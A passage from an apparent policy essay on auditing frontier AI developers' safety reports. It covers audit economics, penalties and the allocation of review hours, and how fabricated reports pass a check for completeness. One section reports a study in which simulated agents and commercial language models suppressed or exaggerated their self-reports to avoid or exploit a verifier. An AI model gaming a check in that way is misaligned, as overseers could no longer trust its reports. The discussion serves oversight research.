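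People in laboratory experiments don't behave quite so strategically. In *Punishment Deters Crime Because Humans Are Bounded in Their Strategic Decision-Making*, Rauhut and Junker (2009) conclude from such experiments that punishment does deter, because people don't reason far enough ahead to reach the predicted rates. Someone who sees a bigger penalty may avoid the offence without working out that inspectors will relax.

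Fines also deterred rule-breaking in an experiment reported in *Encouraging Compliance* (Nosenzo, Offerman and colleagues, 2014). This result is weaker evidence against the paradox, because standard theory already predicts that fines deter in the game used there. For instance, a fine can deter even perfectly strategic players if the authority collects it, because catching a rule-breaker is then worth more to the authority.

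I would be cautious about carrying the laboratory result over to AI developers.

A developer with a legal department probably reasons more strategically than a volunteer in a laboratory experiment, and it can watch what the regulator does year after year. But an office with a fixed annual budget can't cut its reviews as soon as penalties rise, which limits the paradox in the short run.

### What a binding promise changes

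Now suppose the office promises, before developers write anything, to review 51% of reports whatever it finds. A developer that misreports expects to lose 0.51 × 0.5 × 4, or 1.02, to gain 1. Developers therefore do better by reporting honestly, and misreporting falls from 10% to zero with one more percentage point of review. A heavier penalty now helps too, because if the penalty K doubles, the office can promise to review 26% of reports and still keep developers honest.

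*Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents* (Das, Yu and Zhang, 2026) covers promises of this kind for benefit claims and loan applications. Das, Yu and Zhang judge each audit policy by the worst outcome that applicants could settle on, a sensible precaution for a regulator. They also show that once the authority has committed to a policy, higher penalties or cheaper audits can only help the authority.

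In one of their examples, half of the applicants qualify for a payment of 1 and half for a payment of 2. An applicant who falsely claims the higher payment gains 1 but loses 4 if the authority audits the claim. If the authority audits exactly a quarter of the claims for 2, applicants who qualify for only 1 do equally well by lying or telling the truth, and in the worst case they all lie. The authority's average payoff per applicant is then 0.25. If it audits slightly more than a quarter, those applicants all tell the truth and the payoff is nearly 1.9. A regulator should therefore review a little more than the formula requires, especially as it can only guess at the gain from a false claim (g) and the loss if the claim is audited (K).

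Das and colleagues find that, under their assumptions, an authority gains no advantage by waiting to see the claims before it sets its audit rates. One of these assumptions is that no single applicant can noticeably change the overall pattern of claims, which hardly fits a regulator with seven or so large developers.

### Why random review can be enough

The idea that an authority can keep people honest without checking everyone comes partly from research on lending. *Optimal Contracts and Competitive Markets with Costly State Verification* (Townsend, 1979) sought to explain why lenders often accept a fixed repayment and examine a company's finances only when it defaults. In Townsend's model, only the borrower knows its income unless someone pays for an audit, which reveals it exactly. The borrower and lender agree in advance which reports will trigger an audit and how much the borrower will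 pay.

The payment must be the same for every report that isn't audited, because the borrower would otherwise report whichever income required the smallest payment. The best agreement with fixed audit rules looks like ordinary debt. A borrower with a high income pays the agreed sum, and one that reports a low income goes through an audit and pays less.

Townsend showed that auditing every claim of low income can be wasteful. Suppose a borrower owes 50 if its income is 100, and 10 if its income is 20. A borrower with 100 keeps 50 if it reports honestly. If it claims to have 20, it keeps 90 unless it is audited, in which case it loses everything. If the borrower doesn't mind risk, lying is no longer profitable once the chance of an audit reaches 4/9, so the lender can leave more than half of the low claims unaudited. The lender can audit a borrower that dislikes risk even less often. Townsend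 noted that governments already vary the timing of bank audits somewhat at random.

Dilip Mookherjee and Ivan Png extended this result in 1989, showing that random verification can also arise when the borrower is risk averse, as Ahmadzadeh recounts in *Costly State Verification with Limited Commitment* (2026). In Ahmadzadeh's own model, a regulator that can fully commit to its policy inspects some companies at random and rewards those found to have told the truth. An AI regulator could similarly reduce a developer's filing duties for a year after its report passes a deep review.

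Rewards are riskier if the regulator hasn't committed to reviewing. Nosenzo and colleagues note that, in the standard inspection game, bonuses for compliance should in theory increase non-compliance. A regulator that has to pay a bonus whenever a review finds nothing wrong has less reason to review.

A regulator should randomly review claims that a model is safe or that a safeguard works, because developers gain by inventing good news. Lenders audit bad news instead, since borrowers gain by inventing that. Brzustowski and Erlanson (2024), in *Optimal Allowance with Limited Auditing Capacity*, study a similar problem, in which an authority divides something among people who all want as much as possible, and the authority can audit only some of them. The best scheme in that setting combines targeted random audits with changes to what people receive.

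Townsend assumed that an audit always reveals the truth. If a review exposes a false report only half the time, the office has to review twice as many reports to create the same chance of exposure.

### Making the promise believable

A promise to continue reviewing honest developers is hard to keep, because each review costs money and finds nothing. It is also hard to check, because outsiders struggle to tell whether an authority is following a random policy or whether its auditors are making any effort, as Pollrich (2017) explains in *Mediated audits*. If an office reviews ten of 20 reports, a developer can't easily tell whether it chose them at random or picked the ten shortest. The office could address this by holding the draw in public and publishing the hours it spent on each review.

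Another remedy is to give the decision to someone who wants to keep reviewing. Melumad and Mookherjee (1989), in *Delegation as Commitment*, show that a government that delegates tax audits to a manager can do as well as one that has fully committed to an audit policy, even if the manager's pay depends only on public totals. For safety reports, a legislature might judge the head of the review office partly on how many reviews the office completes, so that a run of honest reports doesn't become a reason to stop.

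Ahmadzadeh describes a third possibility, for a regulator that can commit to standards but not to inspections. The regulator announces that it will impose a standard so strict that the company would rather leave the market, unless it inspects the company first. Since the regulator gains nothing if the company leaves, it has a reason to inspect. A comparable rule for AI would be that developers can't release their most capable models until the office has finished its review. This would make the review credible, but any delay at the office would also hold up the developer. Ahmadzadeh's model concerns pollution standards and assumes perfect inspections, so it supports the general idea better than any particular rule.

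### Why developers may stop flagging problems

A reviewer with little time will naturally start with the weaknesses that a developer has admitted. But review is unpleasant even for an honest developer, because it takes up staff time, it may delay a release, and reviewers sometimes make mistakes. If developers can avoid review by not mentioning weaknesses, they will admit fewer of them.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) analysed this problem in *How the Audit Rule Shapes Faithful Factor Explanations in LLMs*, but for language models' explanations of their decisions, not for safety reports. A model answers a question and then scores how much each part of the input influenced its answer. A verifier can test a part's score by changing that part several times and counting how often the answer changes.

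When a verifier can't test everything, concentrating on the parts that a model scores as important can penalize truthful reporting. The verifier makes only three changes per part, which gives a rough estimate, so even a truthful score usually loses some points when tested. A model that scores every part at zero avoids the tests and loses nothing. In a simulation, an agent that always chose its best option reported 63% of the parts truthfully and suppressed the other 37%.

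Zhang and colleagues then kept the total audit budget the same but reserved 10% of it as a review floor, for tests that didn't depend on what the agent reported. Truthful reporting now beat complete suppression in almost all instances, and the agent reported about 98% of the parts truthfully.

In another test, the agent received a bonus for each reported part that the verifier checked. This caused the opposite problem, and the agent exaggerated parts that had no influence. A regulator that simply rewarded developers for flagging weaknesses could expect long lists of trivial ones.

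Real language models were less consistent than the simulated agent. Five commercial models switched almost completely between suppression and truthful reporting when they could see the payoff for each option, but adapted much less when they had only a description of the audit rule. Companies have more time to work out what a rule rewards, so the simulation may predict their behavior better than the language model results do.

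The 10% figure shouldn't become a rule for safety reports, because the necessary floor depends on the details. If changing any part of the input altered the answer half the time, Zhang and colleagues' formulas imply that the floor would have to exceed 25% to make truthful reporting better than complete suppression.

Similar arithmetic applies to a developer that knows about a weakness. Suppose the office reviews 90% of reports with an admitted weakness, and a review costs an honest developer 1. Admitting the weakness then costs 0.9 on average. If the developer hides it, a review still costs 1, plus a penalty of 4 if reviewers find the weakness, which they do half the time. A review then costs the developer 3 on average, so the office has to review at least 30% of reports without an admitted weakness to make hiding cost as much as admitting. If it reviewed only 10% of them, the penalty would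 have to be 16.

Laws in California and New York require officials to review incident reports but not the documents in which developers say that nothing is wrong. This partly creates the wrong incentive, because developers can avoid a required review by not reporting incidents. Penalties for failing to report an incident help, but only if somebody might discover the incident another way.

Reviewers can discourage candour without meaning to. METR trusted Anthropic's other experiments slightly less after the company volunteered flaws in one set of tests. A regulator that always responded this way would teach developers to keep quiet about flaws. It could offset this by penalising developers less for problems they volunteer. American federal sentencing guidelines treat organisations more harshly if they fail to report their own offences.

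### What the law charges for a false statement

Article 101 of the EU AI Act lets the Commission fine a provider of a general-purpose model up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Grounds for a fine include supplying "incorrect, incomplete or misleading information", whether intentionally or through negligence, which covers incomplete documentation as well as invented evidence. It is less certain that this applies to a Model Report that a company submits under the voluntary Code, because the phrase appears in the same clause as failure to answer a formal request for information.

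SB 53 allows civil penalties of up to $1 million per violation for a large developer that makes a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk. It exempts statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. New York's amended RAISE Act allows penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

If the chance of exposure, a·D, is 0.5, a fine deters only gains of up to half its size.

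| Law | Maximum fine | Largest gain it deters if a·D = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | The higher of €15 million and 3% of worldwide turnover | The higher of €7.5 million and 1.5% of turnover |
| California, SB 53 | $1 million per violation | $500,000 |
| New York, RAISE Act, first violation | $1 million | $500,000 |
| New York, RAISE Act, later violations | $3 million | $1.5 million |

These figures are optimistic, because an office would have to review every report and expose half the false ones, or review fewer reports and expose more than half of the false ones among them. If a·D, the chance that a false report is exposed, were 0.05, California's fine would deter gains of only up to $50,000.

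SB 53's heavier duties begin at $500 million in annual revenue. A developer of that size takes in $500,000 in about nine hours, so the fine alone would not deter it from making a false statement to bring a release forward by a day, if the release added even a modest share to its revenue. If the gain is larger than the penalty, no amount of review will deter it. A developer that expects to gain $50 million would accept a $1 million fine even if exposure were certain. Several false statements might count as separate violations, but it would take 50 to match the gain.

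The European fine rises with a company's turnover. A developer with a turnover of €20 billion could face a fine of €600 million, which would deter a violation that gained it €50 million even if the chance of exposure were only about 8%. Some authorities base the fine on the turnover from the offence instead. Das and colleagues mention that China's export control authority fines companies five to ten times their turnover from an unlicensed export. A fine of ten times the gain is enough to deter a violation when the chance of exposure is 10%.

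### Reputation, liability and criminal law

A fine is only part of K. A developer that lied about safety could lose customers and staff, investors could sue it, and prosecutors might charge the people responsible. The Commission can also restrict a model's availability on the European market or withdraw it, which could cost the developer far more than a fine. Judging SB 53 by its $1 million cap is therefore misleading.

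But these other losses would have to be very large. If a developer stands to gain $50 million and the chance of exposure is 0.5, K has to be $100 million. California's fine accounts for $1 million of that, so the other $99 million has to come from damage to the developer's reputation and from the courts.

A false report damages a developer's reputation only if people find out about it. Model Reports and summaries of risk from internal use go to officials in confidence, so customers may never hear about a false statement in them unless the regulator announces it. Lawsuits often cannot begin until someone has suffered harm. Criminal law may work better against invented evidence than against omissions, because an employee who writes false transcripts runs a personal risk and leaves a clearer record of intent.

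Reputation can raise g as well as K. If customers would leave over a bad test result, the developer has more to gain by hiding it. In the inspection game without a binding promise, even a very large K wouldn't reduce misreporting, because a regulator that trusted reputation to keep developers honest would review less. Reputational losses are therefore a good reason to think that modest fines can work alongside a fixed rate of review, but they don't justify doing without review.

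### Letting developers choose their regime

The economist Roland Fryer argued in *The Wall Street Journal* in March 2026 that uniform disclosure rules, including the EU AI Act and RAISE, produce paperwork without revealing which companies are risky. He would let each developer choose between two sets of rules. It could accept full transparency to a certified auditor in return for lighter rules, or keep its secrets and face strict liability, meaning that it would pay for any harm it caused even if it had not been careless. Safe companies should prefer transparency and risky ones should prefer liability, so the regulator could learn something about a company's risk from its choice.

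Suppose transparency costs any company $5 million. A safe company expects to pay $10 million under strict liability, so it chooses transparency. A risky company expects to pay $200 million, so it would like to pretend to be safe. If auditors expose hidden risks half the time, the penalty for pretending must exceed $390 million to deter it. If they expose nine in ten, the threshold falls to about $217 million. Fryer's menu could save review hours on the companies that choose liability, but it still requires deep review of those that choose transparency and heavy penalties for any that hide risks.

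Strict liability works less well when the possible harm exceeds what a developer can pay. A developer with $100 million in assets would treat a $10 billion disaster as a $100 million loss, so it might choose the liability track and take too many risks there.

Fryer also criticizes disclosure too harshly. Reviewers using only public documents found real faults in DeepMind's and Anthropic's arguments, though such documents can't show whether a developer invented its results.

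The menu works best for companies that know how risky they are, but AI developers are often still learning what their models can do. A developer that had honestly misjudged its model might choose transparency, and unless the auditor could tell a mistake from a lie, a penalty large enough to deter liars would ruin that developer too.

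## Dividing a fixed number of review hours among developers

An office that has committed to reviewing a share of reports still has to decide how deeply to review each one. Longer reviews raise D in the deterrence condition a·D·K ≥ g, but on a fixed budget they lower a.

### Detection per hour

For an office with H hours for N reports that spends h hours on each one it draws at random, a = H/(N·h), up to a maximum of 1. The chance that it exposes any particular false report is then

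a·D(h) = (H/N) × D(h)/h.

The office can't change H/N, the number of hours it has per report, so it deters most by choosing the review depth h that maximizes D(h)/h, the detection it gets per hour. But h should never be less than H/N, because at that depth the office already covers every report, and shorter reviews would leave part of the budget unspent.

The best depth depends on how the chance of detecting an omission grows with review time, and nobody seems to have measured this for AI safety reports. An example with invented figures shows how much the shape of that curve matters. Suppose an office has 1,000 hours for ten reports, and that if a report leaves out bad results, h hours of review have a probability D = 1 − e^(−h/50) of exposing the omission. The first 50 hours give a 63% chance of exposing it, and the next 50 add only 23 percentage points. Since each hour adds less than the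 one before, the office should spread its time evenly. Spending 100 hours on every report gives it an 86% chance of exposing any given omission, compared with 49% if it spends 200 hours on each of five reports chosen at random.

Fabricated reports need a minimum depth, because reviewers have to get behind the invented evidence before they can find anything wrong. Let D be zero for the first 200 hours and 1 − e^(−(h−200)/100) after that. The even spread that worked so well for omissions now exposes nothing at all. The best depth is about 350 hours, the point at which one more hour adds as much detection as the average hour so far. A review of that length exposes a fabricated report 78% of the time, but the office can afford fewer than three of them, so the overall chance is 0.22. (Three reviews of 333 hours give the same result.)

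| How the office spends 1,000 hours on ten reports | Chance of exposing an omission | Chance of exposing a fabrication | Penalty needed for omissions, as a multiple of the gain | Penalty needed for fabrications |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 hours on every report | 0.86 | 0 | 1.2 | No penalty is enough |
| 350 hours on reports drawn at random | 0.29 | 0.22 | 3.5 | 4.5 |
| 30 hours on every report, then 350 more on two drawn at random | 0.56 | 0.16 | 1.8 | 6.4 |

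If the office spent 100 hours on every report, it would nearly stop omissions. But it would also give the most dishonest developers a reason to fabricate, because a developer with bad results would do better to invent good ones than to stay silent. The third plan avoids this, with moderate drawbacks on both sides.

An office that has to guess the minimum depth should guess high. In this example, making reviews 100 hours too long lowers the chance of exposing a fabrication from 0.22 to 0.20, while making them 100 hours too short lowers it to 0.16. Reviews of 200 hours or less do nothing to expose fabrication, however many the office does.

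The curve also depends on what reviewers can access. In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) trained neural networks as auditors, varying how much of the audited model's internals each network could see, how many queries it could make and how large it was. More queries and a larger auditor helped more than access to the model's internals when the task was to estimate how differently the model treated two groups of people. But access was decisive for telling whether a developer had passed off the model's response to one input as its response to another.

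The second task is a small-scale version of fabrication, so the result suggests that extra hours may be a poor substitute for access when a regulator suspects invented evidence. For an ordinary statistical check, a regulator that can't get access could ask for more queries instead. In a third task, detecting lies by four large language models, a little access to the model's internals made a large difference, but further access added little. Goyal and colleagues simulated their auditors and trained their own small classifiers for the first two tasks, so their figures for how access, data and computing power trade off won't carry over to a review of a frontier developer.

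### Naming the reports in advance

In the example, developers know the odds of a review but not whose report the office will draw. In *A Theory of Optimal Random Crackdowns*, Eeckhout, Persico and Todd (2010) show that an authority can sometimes do better by picking a group arbitrarily and telling it to expect checks.

They imagine 100 citizens, 50 of whom would never commit a crime. The other 50 would commit one unless they were certain to be caught, and the police can check only 50 people. If the police check at random, everyone has a 50% chance of being caught, so all 50 potential criminals commit crimes. Suppose instead that half the citizens have brown eyes, which has nothing to do with crime, and the police announce that they will check everyone with brown eyes and nobody else. The 25 potential criminals with brown eyes then don't commit crimes, and the crime rate falls from 50% to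 25%.

Concentrating the checks works here because a moderate chance of detection deters nobody. The same can happen with safety reports if penalties are low. In the example of fabricated reports, with three reviews of 333 hours, each review has a 74% chance of exposing a fabrication. The penalty is twice the gain from fabricating. If the office secretly draws three of the ten reports, each developer's expected penalty is 0.44 times the gain, so all ten still gain by fabricating. If the office names three reports in advance, the expected penalty for those three developers is 1.47 times the gain, so they report honestly.

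With a penalty of five times the gain, the secret draw deters all ten developers, while naming three would deter only those three. For intermediate penalties, the office can name a larger group and draw its three reports from it. If the penalty is three times the gain, for example, the office could name six developers, and all six would do better to be honest. An office that relied on California's $1 million fine might therefore have to name its targets, while one that could impose Europe's much larger fines could keep the draw secret.

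Eeckhout and colleagues looked for such behaviour in Belgium, using data on 6.5 million cars from 2000 to 2003. The police in Eastern Flanders announced some of their highway radar controls. An announcement raised the estimated chance that the police would monitor a driver from under 2% to between 20% and 24%. Speeding fell by 2% to 19%, depending on the road and the statistical model. On one highway, the share of drivers who sped fell from about 5% to 4.5%.

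This is a modest effect for a more than tenfold increase in monitoring. The data also can't show directly that concentrated checks beat evenly spread ones, because the police never tried spreading the same effort evenly. Eeckhout and colleagues inferred this advantage from other patterns their theory predicts. For example, when the police received a larger budget for tickets, they announced more controls but kept the chance of monitoring on each type of day about the same.

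The theory also requires that people can't easily move from the watched group to the unwatched one. Citizens can't change their eye colour, and drivers who left the highway would have lost time on country roads. But a developer might hold back a doubtful claim until autumn if it expected a deep review of its spring report. Naming targets therefore suits reports that a developer can't postpone, such as the one it must submit to release a model.

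People do move away from checks when they can. *The Efficient Deployment of Police Resources* (Duflo, Banerjee and Keniston, 2019) describes a randomised trial of checkpoints for drunk drivers in the Indian state of Rajasthan. Some police stations kept their checkpoints on the road where they expected to catch the most drunk drivers, and others rotated them among three roads. Rotating checkpoints cut night accidents by 17% and night deaths by 25%. Fixed checkpoints had no significant effect, and after two weeks they were catching slightly fewer drunk drivers than the rotating ones, despite being on the most promising road.

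An office that always examined the same part of a safety report, such as the tests of whether a model can help with biological weapons, could similarly expect developers to take more care with that part than with the rest. But the office doesn't necessarily need to give every part equal time. In simulations based on the Rajasthan trial, once drivers had learned what to expect from police campaigns, the best plan was a short campaign with 75% of checkpoints on the most popular road.

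### Choosing by risk

A reviewer who has some idea which reports are false can do better than any lottery. The best evidence on how much this helps comes from factory pollution inspections in the Indian state of Gujarat. In *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (2018), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues found that the regulator inspected half of all plants less than once a year but might inspect the ones it expected to pollute most ten times.

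The researchers ran an experiment with the regulator that added inspections at random. According to the research network J-PAL, each plant in the treatment group had one guaranteed inspection in the first quarter of the year and a 66% chance of another in each later quarter, or about three a year on average. These plants were inspected more than twice as often as those in the control group. The researchers then used the results to simulate other policies. The inspections that the regulator chose itself reduced pollution three times as much as the same number of random ones would have, even though its information about the plants was poor.

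The threefold figure comes from a simulation, so it depends on the researchers' model of how plants respond. Still, it strongly supports letting experienced officials use their judgement. An AI regulator has less evidence to work with, because there's little record of which developers tend to misreport or which features of a report predict problems. It can judge the stakes, since a more capable model can do more harm, but it would mostly be guessing which developers are honest.

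American securities law allows some judgement in scheduling reviews but limits it. Section 408 of the Sarbanes–Oxley Act of 2002, passed after the accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom, requires the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) to consider certain risk factors when it schedules reviews of listed companies' filings, including past restatements of results, a volatile share price and company size. The SEC must also review every listed company at least once every three years, even if the company has no notable risk factors.

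The SEC's three-year review interval is too long for frontier AI. A developer that updated its Model Report every six months would submit six reports in that time, and only one would need a review. The SEC's rule also doesn't set how deep a review must be, so an office under budget pressure could meet a similar rule by skimming. A rule for AI should set a minimum frequency and either a minimum number of hours per review or a minimum list of evidence that reviewers must examine.

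### Preventing one disaster

Random selection can be enough for deterrence, but an office that reviews three in ten reports at random has a 70% chance of not reviewing the report on the most dangerous model, and that omission would be hard to defend after a catastrophe.

To prevent harm, the office should rank reports by the expected loss that an hour of review would avert. This is m·D(h)·L/h, where m is the probability that a report is false, D(h) is the probability that a review of h hours detects a false report, and L is the loss from relying on it. Suppose one report has a 5% chance of being false and covers a model that could cause $10 billion in damage. Another has a 30% chance of being false, but its model could cause at most $100 million in damage. If the office would stop a release whenever it found a fabrication, a 350-hour review would avert an expected loss of about $390 million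 in the first case and $23 million in the second. The office should review the first report, even though the second is six times as likely to be false.

The ranking is sensitive to L, and for harms that have never happened, L is a guess. But an office can tell without a precise figure that a model able to help with weapons could do more harm than one that summarises emails. It can sort models into three or four groups by potential harm and debate the boundaries in public.

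Reviewers who want to prevent harm also have to finish before it occurs. In *Regulating Algorithms*, Gillis, Nelson and Spiess (2024) distinguish rules that apply before a firm trains an algorithm, after training but before deployment, and after deployment. Their example is a bank's model for approving loans. A regulator that waits for defaults may punish the bank for an unlucky year. Inspecting the trained model lets the regulator judge the bank's own decision and act before anyone is hurt. They concede that inspection may cost more than measuring results, which matters to a regulator with few resources.

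When a model could cause mass casualties, it is not acceptable to save money by waiting to see whether it does harm. But a review before release has to be quick. Three people each working 40 hours a week on one report would need about three weeks to put in 350 hours. Since European developers don't have to submit a Model Report before the day of release, the AI Office could easily miss a serious fabrication until the public had been using the model for weeks. To prevent harm, it would need a draft or access to the evidence before release. Reviews meant only to deter can wait until reviewers have less work, because a later penalty hurts a developer just as much.

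### Whether an office could review everyone deeply

There are few frontier developers, so an office might be able to audit all of them instead of choosing among them. The signatories of the European Code's safety chapter, plus Meta, total eight companies. At the lowest price that Brundage and colleagues give for AAL-2, auditing all eight once would cost $8 million, a little over half of CAISI's reported budget. Auditing each company twice a year, to match the Code's six-monthly updates, would cost more than the whole budget.

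The office's labour needs are harder to estimate. In a year, 60 staff could run eight assessments the size of Apollo's at OpenAI and still have most of their time left. They could also test all eight companies' leading models with most of their time left if each test took the low end of Stein and colleagues' estimates for a high-risk model, but at the high end they could test fewer than half of those models.

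For now, expert staff seem to be a tighter limit than money. METR and Apollo have most of the experience with this kind of work, and both already have teams committed to developers. For AAL-2, Brundage and colleagues also want auditors to be accredited, to wait for a time after working for a developer, and not to depend on one client for their income. These conditions are sensible, but they shrink an already small pool. If a legislature doubled an office's budget, it might mostly drive up the price of the same few teams at first, though over several years the money could train new ones.

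A regulator in this position should aim to review every frontier developer deeply at least once a year and select which of their reports, models and claims to examine. The trade-off between depth and coverage remains within each developer, because an audit can't examine everything in a company. The ten reports in the 1,000-hour example could equally be ten groups of claims from one developer.

The office can also avoid repeating work. Brundage and colleagues suggest examining each part of a company as often as that part changes. An auditor might assess governance and safety culture once or twice a year, examine decisions about training and release when they happen, and monitor the behaviour of deployed systems automatically. If governance took up 150 hours of a 350-hour review, the office could save most of those 150 hours when it reviewed a second report from the same developer within a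 year. It would still need to check that nothing important had changed, which it could do in a short review.

### Schedules that developers can predict

Regular reviews are convenient, but they also make it easier for a developer to mislead reviewers. In *A benchmark for strategic auditee gaming under continuous compliance monitoring*, Burnat and Davidson (2026) simulated a company that repeatedly reports a figure to an auditor. They tested several audit schedules against several ways of cheating.

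When the company knew the audit dates, it could report honestly on those dates and distort its figures on others, and the auditor never caught it under any schedule. Drawing the dates at random didn't help if the auditor then published them. When the auditor kept them private, the auditor caught the company in every run. The company could also cheat by basing its report on a small sample, so that the auditor would attribute a false figure to chance. This worked even when the auditor checked every period. Requiring a minimum sample size solved this problem, but it would also penalise a company that honestly had little data.

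The auditor could also respond to a suspicious figure by auditing every period from then on. This reduced the harm from a company that always exaggerated by the same amount, but not from one that knew the regular audit dates and behaved well on them. Each remedy fixed one problem, so a regulator would probably need several.

Burnat and Davidson used invented data and did not model what the company would gain or lose, so their simulation can show that a schedule has a loophole but not whether a real developer would use it. The finding about published dates follows mostly from logic, and an office can act on it at no cost. It can publish the share of reports it will review and hold the draw only after developers have submitted their reports. If it wants to name a group in advance because penalties are low, it can still keep the draw within that group secret. It can also set a minimum number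 of test cases for any figure that a report's conclusion depends on.

Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, proposes that conferences and funders commit in advance to having outsiders verify a fixed share of important safety research claims, chosen by lottery. These would include claims that a method reduces catastrophic risk. Researchers would publish a digital fingerprint of their main files so that an inspector could tell if anyone had changed them after release. Navaie also suggests that funders set aside 5% to 10% of their safety research budgets for attempts to refute prominent claims.

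In a small pilot, Navaie read ten papers on AI alignment and found that none cited an independent check of its central claim. Only one person coded the papers, so this is only a rough indication. Nobody has tried the lottery, which is meant for papers rather than reports to regulators. The idea transfers easily to those reports, though, and it fits large developers better than small research groups, which might struggle to support an outside team. The fingerprint would stop a developer from rewriting its logs after the office had drawn its report, but it wouldn't help if the logs were false from the start.

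### Two stages of review

An office can combine these methods by checking every report briefly and a few deeply. The short check would take perhaps 30 hours. Reviewers would look for undefined terms, compare the report with the developer's earlier ones and with its public documents, and list the claims that the conclusion depends on. They would then send the developer a few specific questions, such as how many times it ran each important test.

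A short meeting with staff also takes fairly little time. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) proposes a pilot at a frontier developer with about two audits a week, each taking four employees roughly 90 minutes. The whole pilot would take 132 person-hours of the developer's time, which works out to 22 audits. Two auditors would grade each audit separately before comparing notes, with a target of agreeing on at least 90% of grades. An office could set the same target for its short checks, since a check whose result depends on who did it is a poor basis for choosing where to spend 350 hours.

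After the short checks, the office would choose some reports for deep review based on risk. The model's potential harm should count most, followed by unanswered questions, large changes since the last report, incidents and credible tips. An unjustified refusal to share evidence should also count, and Brundage and colleagues recommend that auditors draw adverse conclusions from such a refusal. Another reason for a fuller review would be that a pass has low predictive value, calculated as Bańka and Chudziak propose.

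The remaining deep reviews would go to reports chosen at random, including ones that looked perfect. These random reviews would serve as the review floor.

In the invented example, spending 30 hours on each of ten reports leaves 700 hours, enough for two deep reviews. Suppose one report is fabricated. If the office picks both reports for deep review at random, it has a 0.16 probability of exposing the fabrication. Suppose it instead picks one by risk and the other at random from the remaining nine. The probability rises to 0.36 if the risk-based pick is the fabricated report 40% of the time, but stays at 0.16 if that pick is right only 10% of the time, as a random pick would be.

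If a developer knows how to look safe and is sure that the office won't choose it by risk, its chance of exposure is only 0.09. The penalty would then have to be almost 12 times the gain to deter it, instead of 6.4 times with two random draws. Choosing by risk therefore catches more of the careless and clumsy developers but deters fewer of the skilful ones. Because so little is known about what predicts a false report, a regulator should start by choosing about half of its deep reviews at random and lower that share if its risk scores prove useful.

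Random reviews are also the only way for an office to learn what problems it is missing. An office that reviews only suspicious reports will find problems mostly in those reports, and may conclude that its suspicions are reliable. Random reviews reveal the missed problems slowly, however. Even if 58% of reports were fabricated, five random reviews at this depth would all come back clean about one time in 20. Twenty reviews would all come back clean about as often if 18% of reports were fabricated. Offices in different countries could reach 20 reviews much sooner by pooling their results.

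Some developers will object that a deep review of a report with no visible fault wastes their time. A lottery at least shows that the office isn't accusing anyone. Eeckhout and colleagues thought the Belgian police probably rotated their announced controls for a similar reason, to share the burden fairly, since under their theory the police could have watched the same road all the time.

### AI-assisted reading

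Software can already do much of the reading in a short check. It can compare a 200-page system card with the previous one, find figures that disagree, and list every claim that has no evidence attached. Suppose this cuts the human time for a short check from 30 hours to six, and the check still catches as many omissions. Across ten reports, the office saves 240 hours. If it spends them on deep reviews drawn at random, the chance of exposing a fabrication rises from 0.16 to 0.21. The entire increase comes from the extra hours people spend on evidence, because reading a report faster doesn't expose a fabrication that is internally consistent.

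False alarms could use up much of the time the software saves. If it flags 50 possible problems in each report and a person needs 20 minutes to dismiss each one, the office uses about 17 of the 24 hours it saved per report. The office should judge a tool by how many staff hours it takes to confirm a real problem, rather than by how many problems the tool flags.

The best-documented use of AI to read material in an AI safety investigation was on logs. The three researchers from METR and Redwood Research who investigated the Hugging Face attack were limited to seven questions agreed in advance and could not query the main model involved, as Goyal and colleagues point out. But they had about 1.2 million message-board entries to get through. At ten seconds each, a person would need more than 3,300 hours, or nearly two years of full-time work, to read the entries alone. At the $250,000 a year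 assumed earlier for one member of staff, this would cost about $475,000. The AI-assisted analysis cost about $400,000, took far less time and also covered the agents' transcripts.

That analysis is part of the deep stage of review, which has the most material to read. It doesn't show how well software would screen safety reports, and it suggests that reading logs will stay expensive even when few people are involved. Brundage and colleagues expect automation to make audits cheaper, but they add that higher stakes may justify spending more on computing, which could cancel the savings.

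An office can measure the first stage itself. It could plant errors in copies of old reports and count how many its staff find in 30 hours, how many the software finds, and how many they find together. If it also made omissions in some copies and added consistent sets of fabricated results to others, it would get a first estimate of D(h) to replace the invented curves. This would take a few hundred hours once, which is a lot for an office with 1,000 hours a year but very little for one with 60 staff.

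Developers have the same software. Honest developers can use it to fix mistakes before submitting a report, which saves everyone time, but dishonest ones can use it to remove the inconsistencies that a short check would catch. As both sides get better tools, a clean result from the first stage will become weaker evidence of honesty, so the office should move the hours it saves to deep reviews instead of cutting its budget. It should also avoid screening a developer's report only with that developer's own model. Adding a competitor's model costs little, and a person can check the places where the two models' results differ.

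## Why fabricated reports survive a reading that catches incomplete ones

In a short check of a safety report, reviewers mostly look for gaps and contradictions. A developer that invents its evidence can avoid both by writing the evidence to fit the report.

### Four ways a report can mislead

The developer that reported a 98% refusal rate for requests about nerve agents could have misled its readers in four ways.

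A developer might have made an honest error, such as a slip in a spreadsheet that turned 89% into 98%. Nobody adjusted the rest of the report to match, so the figure will often contradict another table, and a reviewer can find it by recalculating. The developer also has no reason to protect the mistake. Anthropic, for example, found its own error about training pressure after METR asked for details.

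Readers can notice an omission only if they know what should be in the report. The EU's Code of Practice helps by listing what a Model Report must contain. If a report has no results for cyberattacks, an official can check it against that list and ask for them. The developer's own test plan is a better checklist because it names each test.

When a developer presents results selectively, every figure in the report is true and every section is filled in. The developer might have reported only the best of ten runs, or chosen the scoring rule after seeing the results. A careful reader may notice an odd choice, such as a threshold that differs from last year's, but needs the full log of runs to see what was left out.

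A fabricated report can pass a check for missing sections because a competent author starts from the template and fills in every heading. The Code requires a Model Report to include at least five random samples for each evaluation, which makes it harder to obscure results with a summary, but a developer willing to invent a table of results can also invent five transcripts.

| How the report misleads | Trace in the text | Check that exposes it |
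|---|---|---|
| Honest error | Figures that disagree | Recalculating; asking the authors |
| Omission | A missing or thin part | Comparing the report with a template, the test plan or an earlier report |
| Selective presentation | Unexplained choices of sample, threshold or model version | Reading the log of all runs, including discarded ones |
| Invention | Possibly none | Comparing the report with evidence the developer did not write, such as a re-run test |

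### What a complete report proves

Under Bayes' rule, a reader should multiply the odds that a report is honest by the chance that an honest report would look this complete and consistent, divided by the chance that a fabricated one would. If both chances are 90%, the odds are multiplied by one, so completeness and consistency are no evidence of honesty.

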